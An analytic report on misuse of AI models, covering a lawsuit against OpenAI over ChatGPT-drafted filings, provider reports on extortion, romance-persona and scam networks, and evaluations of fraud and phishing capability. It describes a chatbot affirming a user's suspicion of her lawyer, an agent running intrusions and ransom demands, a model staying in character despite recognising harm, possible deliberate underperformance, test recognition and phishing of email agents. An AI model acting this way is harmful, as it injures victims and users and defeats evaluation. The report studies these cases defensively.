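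The higher dismissal rate is better supported, although many recent cases are still open and the ones that end early are not typical. Cohen-Sasson suggests that models supply citations and formal language, while federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Another explanation is that easier drafting brings in weaker cases, and his data cannot show which is right. Among the cases that had ended, 17.5 percent of the freely written complaints were flagged, so perhaps one flagged complaint in five was written in that style without AI.

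The second row is the most useful for assessing abuse. A serial litigant who used a model to file more lawsuits would appear in the data repeatedly, but the flagged complaints came more often from new names. This pattern doesn't rule out a small number of harassers, and the data miss anyone who files dozens of motions in a single case. The best-documented dispute of that kind is now the subject of a lawsuit against OpenAI.

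### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026 an American insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over one woman's use of ChatGPT. The following account comes from the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), whose allegations remain unproven. According to the complaint, the woman worked for another company, Nippon Express USA, whose staff the insurer covered, though some reports call her a former employee of the insurer.

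She had received long-term disability benefits for injuries to her hands and elbows until the insurer stopped paying in 2021. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. The insurer paid her, and she gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

On 3 January 2025 she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, about two weeks later, filed a motion to reopen the case that ChatGPT had drafted. The judge refused in February, finding that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added the insurer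 to it.

Reports of how much she filed differ because they count different things. The complaint gives separate figures for each lawsuit.

| | First lawsuit | Second lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Motions and similar requests | 21 | 44 |
| Requests for judicial notice | not listed separately | 14 |
| Notices and statements | 8 | – |
| Subpoenas | 1 | – |
| Separate filings | 30 | 57 |

A request for judicial notice asks the court to accept a fact without proof. The second column adds up to 57 instead of 58 because one docket number appears in both lists. The total is therefore 87, excluding the first motion to reopen and the complaints. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* and *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) give only the 30 from the first lawsuit. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives "over 60 filings and a subpoena", which is consistent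 with the 65 motions from both lawsuits.

The insurer puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each of the 87 filings, though some of the money must have gone toward answering the second lawsuit as a whole. It also asks for $10 million in punitive damages.

The insurer's evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings is mostly their style. They share the chatbot's phrasing and layout, including a small picture of the scales of justice beside some headings. One filing cited a decision at a page where the insurer's lawyers found an unrelated case, and ChatGPT produced the same citation when they asked it about the supposed decision. The woman had also described ChatGPT to the court as a tool for people like her.

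Nippon Life alleges that she could not have filed so much without the model, but nobody has tested that claim. The 57 filings in the second lawsuit came at a little over one a week, which a determined person could manage with a book of legal forms. The first lawsuit moved much faster. In about three weeks, the court's record grew from entry 37, her motion, to entry 94, the order refusing it, though that count includes entries by everyone involved. The insurer adds that her injured hands would have slowed her down. But supporters of access to justice also hope for tools that let someone with injured hands put her case to a court.

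### Three legal theories and OpenAI's reply

The insurer's first theory is tortious interference with a contract, which means wrongly inducing somebody to break an agreement. The insurer has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally persuaded the woman to breach it. The dates make persuasion harder to show, because she had already told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case when, by the insurer's own account, she asked ChatGPT for legal help. The model may have strengthened her wish and given her the means to act on it, but it does not seem to have given her the idea.

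The second theory is that she abused the legal process and OpenAI aided her. The third is that OpenAI practised law without a license. An Illinois statute from the 1800s bars any unlicensed "person" from doing so, with an exception for people who represent themselves. Kalish argues that a friend who gave the same help as ChatGPT would clearly have broken this law. He also notes that the insurer did not use a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, which seems a closer fit. In an 1841 case, the Illinois Supreme Court said such limits were meant to protect litigants from unskilled helpers, whereas in this lawsuit the litigant's opponent is invoking the law.

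In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI said that the woman was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judges in her cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It also denied that ChatGPT can have the knowledge or intent that the first two theories require.

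The insurer replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and, the insurer alleges, knew of the chats through its monitoring. The insurer also cited OpenAI's description of AI agents in a hacking incident as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms also helps people without intending anything, but ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating her. As of 9 October 2026, the court had not ruled on the motion to dismiss.

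### What abuse of process requires

According to Nippon Life, abuse of process in Illinois requires both an ulterior purpose and a use of the legal process that is not proper in the regular conduct of a case. Using a procedure for its intended purpose is not abuse, even if the person using it is angry, wrong or tiresome.

The number of filings alone may not be enough to show abuse. A litigant who files 87 weak motions to get her benefits back is using the court for its intended purpose, and each motion is an ordinary step that the judge can refuse. A large number of filings can be evidence that a litigant wants to exhaust the other side, particularly if they continue after a judge has ruled on the point, but they can also come from someone who sincerely believes in her case and won't give up.

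The insurer argues that the woman had an ulterior purpose because her anger turned the lawsuits into revenge. However, people who sue are often angry, and the judge who refused to reopen the first case attributed her motion to regret about the settlement. Filing out of regret sounds more like mistaken persistence than harassment.

Particular acts are stronger evidence of abuse than the total. She sent the insurer a subpoena in a closed case, giving it five days to produce documents that included confidential legal communications. She tried to question a senior executive, although the insurer says she knew he had nothing to do with her claim. After the insurer's lawyer was injured in an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his medical condition, even though the judge had already given him more time.

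The most serious allegation is the insurer's claim that she emailed an arbitration body to say the court had accepted her accusations of misconduct, when it had declined to do so. If that is true, she used the court's record to gain an advantage that the court had refused her. ChatGPT's role would still be unclear, because the insurer does not say in its complaint that the model suggested the email.

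To make OpenAI liable as well, the insurer has to show that the company knowingly took part. A model that drafts one motion at a time may be unable to tell the homeowner with the missing bathroom from a person on her eightieth filing, unless it can see her earlier filings.

### Forged legal demands

The subpoena in the Nippon case came from a litigant in a real case, and the insurer calls it improper, not forged. A forged subpoena is made to look as if it came from a court or lawyer who never issued it. In a false emergency data request, someone posing as a police officer tells a company that a life is in danger and asks for a user's details without a court order. In a sham takedown notice, the sender claims rights in somebody else's work so that a website will remove it.

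There is much less evidence of language models writing such forgeries than of their use in genuine lawsuits. The fraud does not depend on them, since hackers obtained customer data from Apple and Meta with forged emergency requests in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model can imitate the wording of an official demand, but these documents are short and follow a standard pattern that a forger could copy from a real one. A false request is convincing when it appears to come from a genuine sender, such as a stolen police email account, and better writing does not provide that. Models are more likely to help with takedown notices, where a forger may want thousands of slightly different versions and many websites check little beyond the form.

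### Sanctions, filing limits and access to justice

Courts have mostly responded to AI by punishing false citations. In New York, anyone who signs a filing vouches for it, even without a lawyer. According to *From Process to Evidence*, if a judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, a self-represented litigant who uses AI must review and certify the text as an attorney would. Pierga describes a $10,000 penalty from a Missouri appeals court for a frivolous appeal with invented cases, and a $2,900 fine in western Michigan. In January 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit chose not to penalise a self-represented man whom it suspected of the same thing, but reminded litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter".

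The duty to verify citations falls hardest on the people least able to meet it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that a model can invent a case. It calls sanctions reactive and unevenly applied. Sanctions also do little to stop deliberate harassment. Fines do little to deter someone who cannot pay them, and an abusive filing passes the check if its citations are all genuine. More abusive filings will pass as models make fewer mistakes.

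Other remedies limit volume directly. A judge can cap the length of documents, which reduces the reading but not the number of filings. A judge can also require a persistent litigant to get permission before filing anything more. The opponent then does not have to answer every new motion, although the court still has to read the requests for permission. Such an order can also delay a valid claim, so it is better suited to a person who has repeatedly lost on the same point than to one who writes a lot.

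Harassers can misuse some of the remedies for abusive filings. Federal Rule 11 allows penalties for baseless filings, after a 21-day warning that gives the other side time to withdraw them. In the Nippon case, the woman sought Rule 11 penalties against the insurer's lawyer, which gave the other side another document to answer. According to the complaint, she skipped the warning.

Banning AI from self-represented filings would be simpler, but Cohen-Sasson argues that courts would struggle to enforce a ban and that it would take help away from people with good claims. He also points out that if plaintiffs without lawyers file 55 percent more cases and win at the same rate, about 55 percent more of them win. Many would otherwise have no help. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* cites a legal aid lawyer's estimate that up to half of low-income New York tenants facing eviction come to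 court without a lawyer, despite a 2017 law that guarantees them one.

Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, describes how wider access to justice may make it harder for courts to deliver justice. Most people with a legal claim never pursue it, so even a modest fall in the cost of suing could bring in more cases than judges can handle well. Only Congress can add permanent federal judges, and it rarely does. A backlog would hurt everyone, including homeowners and tenants.

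Georgetown Law points to companies that buy debts and sue in bulk, hoping that the borrowers never respond. If these companies draft with AI, they can file more cases that they win by default, whatever the merits. Rules that apply only to people without lawyers would not limit these companies' filings.

Some courts are trying to improve the help people get before they file. Alaska's court system worked with a technology company on a chatbot for self-represented litigants. It also trains clerks and librarians to accept that visitors have already asked an AI and to direct them to reliable sources. This could keep some people from pursuing a case because of a misunderstanding, if a clerk explains early what a settlement means. It offers little protection against someone who understands the rules and files anyway.

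## Criminal use on record

Most of what the public knows about how criminals use language models comes from the companies that run the models. These companies can examine activity on their own services, and they publish some of the cases in which they banned an account. They report no arrests in the cases described here, so no court has tested their claims.

### Sorting stolen data

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organizations and blackmail them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including health services, emergency services and government bodies.

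The agent searched for weak points, entered the networks and copied files. It extracted thousands of people's records, some with medical and financial details, and used each victim organization's financial data to set the ransom. Each organization got a separate ransom note with exact sums, staff numbers and threats based on the regulations in its industry. The agent also drafted plans to profit in other ways, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

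The criminal set the goal and gave the agent standing instructions, including a false claim to be an authorized security tester. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody paid.

Anthropic also describes a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to sort records that malware had stolen from people's computers. Claude categorized the websites each victim had visited and ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited those sites.

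Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organizations in the spring of 2026, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, this person built a search engine that combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, then put it on the dark web so that visitors could look up a political movement's associates by name. Claude's main contribution to the search engine was software, which can keep running after Anthropic bans the account.

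Most of the profiling from public sources in Anthropic's 2026 cases was for governments. An actor linked to Iran automated the profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. In China, an operator used Claude to compile dossiers on religious leaders and private citizens, work that Anthropic says would otherwise have required a team of analysts. No stalkers appear in these cases, but that is only weak evidence that stalkers are rare, because a stalker who looks up one woman leaves a short conversation much like that of a tenant checking on a landlord.

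### A dating network with 4,700 invented people

None of the scam-compound insiders interviewed up to 2025 had seen a model build trust entirely on its own. By April 2026, an app studio in China was using Claude to do this on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 artificial personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users got a limited number of matches and messages and paid for more.

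About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, hired for jobs Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls and following users on social media. Their presence made the whole app look genuine. For some of their messages, these workers just tapped one of three replies suggested by a small model from another company.

The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app and didn't mention the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

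Anthropic does not say how much the studio earned, and people paid for chat credits, not for a fake investment that could take all their savings. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can keep thousands of people talking, but not that it can persuade them to hand over large sums.

A network that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" used people for that last step. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that men in Indonesia clicked on advertisements for a dating service and reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human workers continued the conversation with help from ChatGPT and some automation. A "mentor" then pressed the target to make larger and larger payments, the last of which the scammers called the "kill".

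The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising attracted people more than AI-written text did. The handover to a "mentor" matches the division of work in the scam compounds.

### Fake lawyers and false careers

Another network, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to other scammers. It posed as at least six law firms that could recover the money. Its members promised to charge nothing until the victim had been repaid, then asked for a 15 percent fee in advance. OpenAI found that they used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and make them sound as if an American lawyer had written them. They also used it to produce false attorney registration records, bar association membership cards and confidentiality agreements meant to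 stop victims from seeking help.

People ran the accounts and websites, chose what to send and collected the payments in cryptocurrency. Some victims may have lost thousands of dollars each, judging by the scammers' own messages. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms confirm the scam itself.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) also describes forged documents. A network in Cambodia made images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, and some of its workers posed as police and demanded fines. The network may have contacted hundreds of people, and its total takings are unknown. Deceiving its targets with forgeries is easier than deceiving a large company with a false request for data, because each target is a frightened person looking at a phone, who may not know that bar associations keep a register of lawyers.

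The largest claimed uplift is for North Korean workers who take remote technology jobs under false identities and send the money home. They used Claude to invent work histories, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and do the job once hired. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with current employment, and 61 percent of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps. The workers had to get through the interviews and deal with colleagues themselves.

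Anthropic concludes that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without the model, whereas their predecessors had needed years of training. If so, they had almost no chance of success without it, and nearly all of their success is uplift. The evidence is the questions they asked the model, such as how to use an email program or what a smiley means. These questions show gaps in knowledge, but people also ask a model about things they could work out more slowly alone, and Anthropic could not observe these workers without the model. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that total covers all the workers, including those who need no help.

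### What a provider can see

A provider sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own service. The dating studio used models from several companies for separate jobs, and the other companies could see how their models fitted in only after Anthropic shared its findings. The French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared under the customers' names. Providers don't see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on his own computer.

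Providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse. The cases OpenAI describes are often more mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people the company banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. The two companies may be describing different parts of the same range of misuse.

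OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate may undercount use by scammers, because a scammer asking for a translation is harder to recognise than a worried person pasting in a suspicious message. It also doesn't measure harm, since one scam script can reach thousands of people.

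No provider can observe what the same criminals would have achieved without a model. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, which is reasonable for an investigator but lacks an experiment's comparison group. The most automated operations were not always the worst, and Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### How much malicious email models write

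Another approach is to estimate how many of the messages criminals send were written by a model. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, a paper for the 2025 ACM Internet Measurement Conference, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of emails, dated February 2022 to April 2025, that the security company Barracuda had caught. By April 2025, models had written an estimated 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the business email compromise, according to Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*. In business email compromise, the attacker typically poses as an executive or a supplier to get a payment.

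Nobody can tell for certain who wrote a criminal's email. The researchers therefore used text detectors and calibrated them on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. Let f be the share of human emails that a detector wrongly flags, s the share of model-written emails that it catches, and q the share of all emails that it flags. The true share of model-written emails, θ, is then

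θ = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

The same detector can overestimate how common a practice is when it is rare and underestimate it when it is widespread. Suppose, as an invented example, that the false positive rate f is 5 percent and the sensitivity s is 80 percent. If the detector flags 14 percent of emails, the true share is 12 percent. If it flags 51 percent, the true share is about 61 percent.

The old emails give a good estimate of f, although f may have risen since then if people have begun to write more like chatbots. Estimating s is harder because criminals may use different models from those researchers use to generate test emails, or may edit the results. The sample also leaves out every malicious email that Barracuda missed. If models help emails get past filters, the model-generated share is higher among all malicious emails than among those caught.

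Attackers do seem to use AI partly to avoid filters. Hao told TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that they were mainly using it to do this and to remove mistakes. The model-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors, but they did not seem more urgent or emotionally manipulative. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers appear to test reworded versions of the same message, as advertisers do. Most of this helps attackers produce more emails, with little sign of the tailored persuasion that Heiding and colleagues tested.

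The gap between 51 and 14 percent is consistent with how much writing each scheme requires. A spammer needs many variations on one text, whereas someone posing as a finance director may need only three plausible sentences and some knowledge of the company, so writing was never the main effort. The FBI puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, but the 14 percent can't be applied to that sum, because nobody has measured whether the model-written emails succeed more or less often than the others.

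Later figures are higher but not comparable. *SoK*, a survey of model-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues, cites an industry report in which 82.6 percent of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That figure can't show how much the practice has grown since April 2025, because phishing is a different category from spam as a whole and from business email compromise, and a "sign of AI use" may be much less than a whole email written by a model. Microsoft (2026) says in its annual security review that AI is changing the speed, scale and personalization of social engineering, which is consistent with growth but doesn't give a rate.

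### Official fraud totals

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI also counted complaints that refer to AI separately for the first time. PPC Land reports the totals, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports how much came from investment scams.

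| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Average loss | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Share of losses from investment scams | 41% | 71% |

Complaints that mention AI make up 2 percent of the total and 4 percent of the losses. Their average loss is nearly twice as high, but this may have little to do with AI, since investment scams cost victims about $118,000 each and make up a larger share of the AI group's losses.

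The FBI says the AI count may be too low, and for written messages it almost certainly is. A victim may notice a fake video of a celebrity but cannot tell that a model wrote an email. Chen, Wu and colleagues cite reported losses of only $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models, just over 1 percent of the FBI's AI total, even though the detectors find so much AI text in phishing. The count could also include cases where the criminal used no AI, for example if he promised profits from an imaginary AI trading program and the victim mentioned the program.

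The US Federal Trade Commission collects consumers' fraud reports separately. Reported losses for 2024 were more than $12.5 billion, about a quarter more than the year before. The commission sorts the reports by the type of scam, how the scammer made contact and how the victim paid, not by whether the scammer used AI. Some people report to both agencies, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

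The growth in losses is a poor measure of how much AI has helped criminals. The FBI's total rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and the $893 million in losses linked to AI would cover only a fifth of that even if there had been none the year before. Some of those victims would also have lost money to a scammer who wasn't using a model. People aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion, according to AARP, about 60 percent more than in 2024, and that rise makes up roughly two-thirds of the whole increase. Scammers who can keep up longer conversations may be seeking out people with retirement savings, but older victims may also have become more willing to report, and the totals can't be used to separate these explanations.

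## Tests of models for these capabilities

Fraud totals can't show how much a model contributed, so developers and government institutes also test models directly. Tests measure whether a model can do a harmful task, whether it will do it when asked, or whether a person does it better with the model's help.

### One request and three measurements

Suppose a tester asks two models, 100 times each, where Joan Tipton spends her Thursday evenings, which a model can work out only by combining several public pages. The stronger model refuses 98 times and answers correctly twice. The weaker model refuses 40 times and makes up an answer the other 60. The stronger model gets a much better refusal score even though it is the only one that can find her.

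A 98 percent refusal rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps asking. If the attempts are independent, a stalker who asks 35 times has about an even chance of getting the answer, unless the provider notices and closes his account.

What the stalker gains depends on what he could have done alone. Let w be the probability that the model agrees, a the probability that it then answers correctly, and p₀ his chance of success with a search engine. If he goes back to the search engine whenever the model fails, and the two are independent, his uplift in success is

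Δ = w × a × (1 − p₀)

If p₀ is 60 percent, asking the strong model once adds 0.8 percentage points to his chance of success, and asking it 35 times adds about 20. If he was certain to find the running club anyway, the model doesn't raise that chance at any refusal rate, though it may save him time. The formula also assumes that he recognises wrong answers. If he believes the weak model's made-up answers, he may do worse than without it.

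### The UK's fraud test

Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentHarm and Meta's CyberSecEval 3, are now mostly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has since built a test specifically for fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) questioned 14 models about romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts helped design the scenarios.

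Each scenario consists of 12 fixed questions that follow a fraud from planning to scaling up. One version openly states a criminal purpose and the other gives an innocent one. The researchers ran 20,088 combinations of question, model and setting five times each. GPT-4.1 graded the responses on two six-point scales, one for how usable the material was and one for how far it went beyond a web search.

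| Score | Usable material | Share | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic advice | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organized than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready to use, or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find facts | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provide relatively little uplift for fraud unless someone makes an extensive effort to get around their safeguards. But the shares they report include responses to openly criminal questions, which the models mostly refused and which a real fraudster has no reason to ask. The published averages imply that roughly half to two-thirds of the responses to innocently worded questions scored at least 3 for information, which on the test's scale means they would save a fraudster some research.

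The paper attributes the extra help to splitting a fraud into innocent-looking questions. However, the researchers split it the same way in both versions and changed only the stated purpose, so the experiment measures the effect of the stated purpose.

Mai and colleagues did not measure uplift directly, because they had nobody answer the same questions with a search engine. Instead, experts judged what a search would have found, which Mai and colleagues list as a limitation.

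A refusal gets the lowest score on both scales, so a low average can reflect either refusals or a lack of ability. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the institute's own summary, concludes that safety training rather than capability determines the risk. Its main evidence comes from two open-weight models that other people had altered to stop them refusing, which produced ready-to-use material in 22.5 percent of their responses, about four times the overall rate.

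Both altered models were small, and the researchers did not test a leading model with its refusals removed, so the comparison can't show how much capability matters once a model agrees to help. Mistral Medium, a commercial model with its ordinary safeguards, had the highest average score for information on innocently worded questions.

The institute's summary also says that the most harmful responses came almost entirely from models with weakened or missing safeguards, but the paper's numbers don't seem to support this. The two altered models were only two of about 30 model settings, so even if 22.5 percent of their responses were ready to use, they would have produced only about a quarter of all such responses.

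Among models that can reason before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help. This may be because models stop reasoning sooner when they refuse, rather than because reasoning makes them more useful to a fraudster. One model refused a question in one run and gave technical details in response to the same question in another, so a single refusal is weak evidence of how it will respond next time.

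### Coding agents that copy a website

A phishing email often leads to a copy of a real login page. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) gave 40 coding agents a picture of a website and used five different prompts to ask each agent to copy it. They counted a copy as a success if it ran without a person changing it.

At least 16 agents never produced a working site, and nine produced one every time. The researchers then compared screenshots of the working copies with the original, pixel by pixel. GPT-5-Codex scored 100 percent for similarity, GPT-5 scored 96 and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 92. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 54, and none of the other agents listed scored above 31.

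These percentages are relative because the researchers scored the most similar copy 100 and the least similar 0, so 100 does not mean a perfect copy. They also didn't ask people whether the sites would fool them. A copy with the right logo and a slightly shifted layout might deceive a visitor and still score poorly.

The paper's methods section reports no refusals, but according to its results section, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused. Both have a success rate of zero, as do the Llama models, which mostly described how to build the site without building it. The older Claude Opus 4 succeeded every time, which is evidence that Opus 4.5 scored zero because it refused rather than because it lacked the ability. The success rates alone don't distinguish between the two.

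### When a model recognises a test

Malloy and Tegawende suggest that some advanced models may have suspected misuse and deliberately written poor code. Current models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Refusal scores can be too high or too low when a model identifies a question as a possible test. The model may refuse a question that it would answer for an ordinary user, or it may help because it treats the fraud as having no real victim. In the UK test, one model's reasoning considered whether the questions came from a security tester, but concluded that they "strongly" indicated malicious intent, and the model refused.

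The twelve questions in the UK test cover a fraud from start to finish, so their criminal purpose is easier to recognise than that of real criminals' requests. The network of fake law firms that OpenAI banned, for example, used ChatGPT mostly to translate and polish messages. A model could refuse every openly criminal question in the test and still help with those tasks.

### Simulated victims

Some researchers test deception over a whole conversation by having a second model play the victim. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SE-VSim. The attacking model poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tries to get personal details, financial information or facts about patents. The victim model gets a description of a personality trait, such as high agreeableness or low conscientiousness.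 Each model reads the conversation so far and writes the next message.

The researchers generated 900 malicious conversations and 450 harmless ones. Two people and GPT-4o-mini rated each malicious conversation as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful, and their ratings largely agreed. An attacker could get credit for winning the victim's trust without yet getting the information, which makes sense because many real scams begin by winning trust.

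Simulated victims described as highly agreeable or highly conscientious tended to give in more fully. Kumarage and colleagues note that this matches research on real people, and treat the match as evidence that the simulation is realistic. The evidence is weak because a model playing an agreeable person will tend to go along with requests, since that is what "agreeable" means, and it may have learned the same psychology from its training data.

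The paper also cites research that could support either result on conscientiousness. Its background section links low conscientiousness to falling for phishing, while its results link high conscientiousness to obeying an apparent authority.

Each conversation also runs for a fixed ten turns, whereas a real person can escape a scam by not replying after the first message. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which could make them too easy to deceive. Safety training could have the opposite effect by making a model quick to spot a scam.

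*From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of success than earlier simulators, which looked only for requests for personal information within the chat. In its system, PhishSim, the simulated victim must also take a step outside the chat, such as entering a password on a fake website. This addresses a limitation of the phishing trials, which did not show whether a click led to a loss. However, the simulated victim gives up nothing of value when it enters a password.

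People who know the crime can also check a simulation. In *VishBox v2*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran 571 rounds of simulated voice phishing and included police experts in the evaluation. The results supported the realism of the procedure. Police officers can tell whether a simulated caller follows the steps real criminals use, but their judgment doesn't establish how many people would believe the call.

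*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* uses simulations to study how a scam develops, tracing tactics and escalation from one turn to the next.

### AI agents as the real targets

A phishing test can use the actual target when that target is an AI agent that manages somebody's inbox. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) first tested six such agents on phishing emails from public collections, some of them about 20 years old. All six detected every email and complied with none.

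The researchers then used an automated process to write new emails and revise its approach according to how each agent responded. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more susceptible:

J = 0.5 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × (1 − F₁)

D is the share of phishing emails the agent detects, C is the share of malicious requests it complies with, and F₁ measures how well it separates phishing from genuine email. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on new emails before the process adapted them to it, and 0.95 afterward. Since the D and F₁ terms can add up to at most 0.7, a score of 0.95 means the agent complied with more than 80 percent of the requests.

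Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained comparatively stable. All six agents had scored perfectly on the old emails, which hid this difference. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so the test does not show whether other security measures would have stopped the disclosure.

### The missing trial with novices

No published randomized trial appears to have compared novices' attempts at social engineering or profiling with and without a model. Chen, Wu and colleagues list 56 studies of model-written phishing in their survey and describe none of them as such a trial. In field experiments such as the one by Heiding and colleagues, skilled researchers ran the attacks.

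The closest trial to a test of these capabilities concerns hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without a model.

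Most of the differences were not statistically significant, partly because the trial was small. With about 78 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more when roughly half the participants succeed. Dividing the participants by skill makes the groups even smaller, so the novices' 18-point gain could be real or due to chance.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that the models helped them get started more than finish. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those had to follow up at least three times. The measured gain therefore depends on how readily the models complied as well as on what they could do. The gain may not carry over to fraud, where a novice can usually write a first message unaided and the harder problem is getting paid.

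A similar trial for social engineering looks feasible. Francia and colleagues describe an earlier study, SpearSim, in which people wrote deceptive messages. Writers who received more information about a target deceived more recipients. Researchers could instead give all the writers the same information, give a randomly chosen half access to a model, and send the messages to people who have agreed to take part.

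A test of profiling could have novices research volunteers, who would then check the results. If 60 percent of novices with a search engine and 75 percent of those with a model found a particular fact, the trial would need about 150 novices in each group to detect the difference reliably.

None of the tests described here covers lawsuits or official complaints. A test for misuse of these procedures would be harder to score, because a model that drafts a good motion could be helping either a harasser or a homeowner with a legitimate claim.

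### Anthropic's thresholds and system cards

Some AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and for automated research. It has none for fraud, profiling or harassment through the courts. Anthropic says that the policy concerns catastrophic risks and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other harms.

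Anthropic has no fraud threshold, but one may exist elsewhere. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set their own policies, and the EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons applies when a model can significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use such weapons. For ordinary misuse, Anthropic publishes measures of a model's willingness to help. It reports that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most harmful requests and rarely refused legitimate ones. Both measures are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless. Neither measures how well the model could run a scam if it agreed to.

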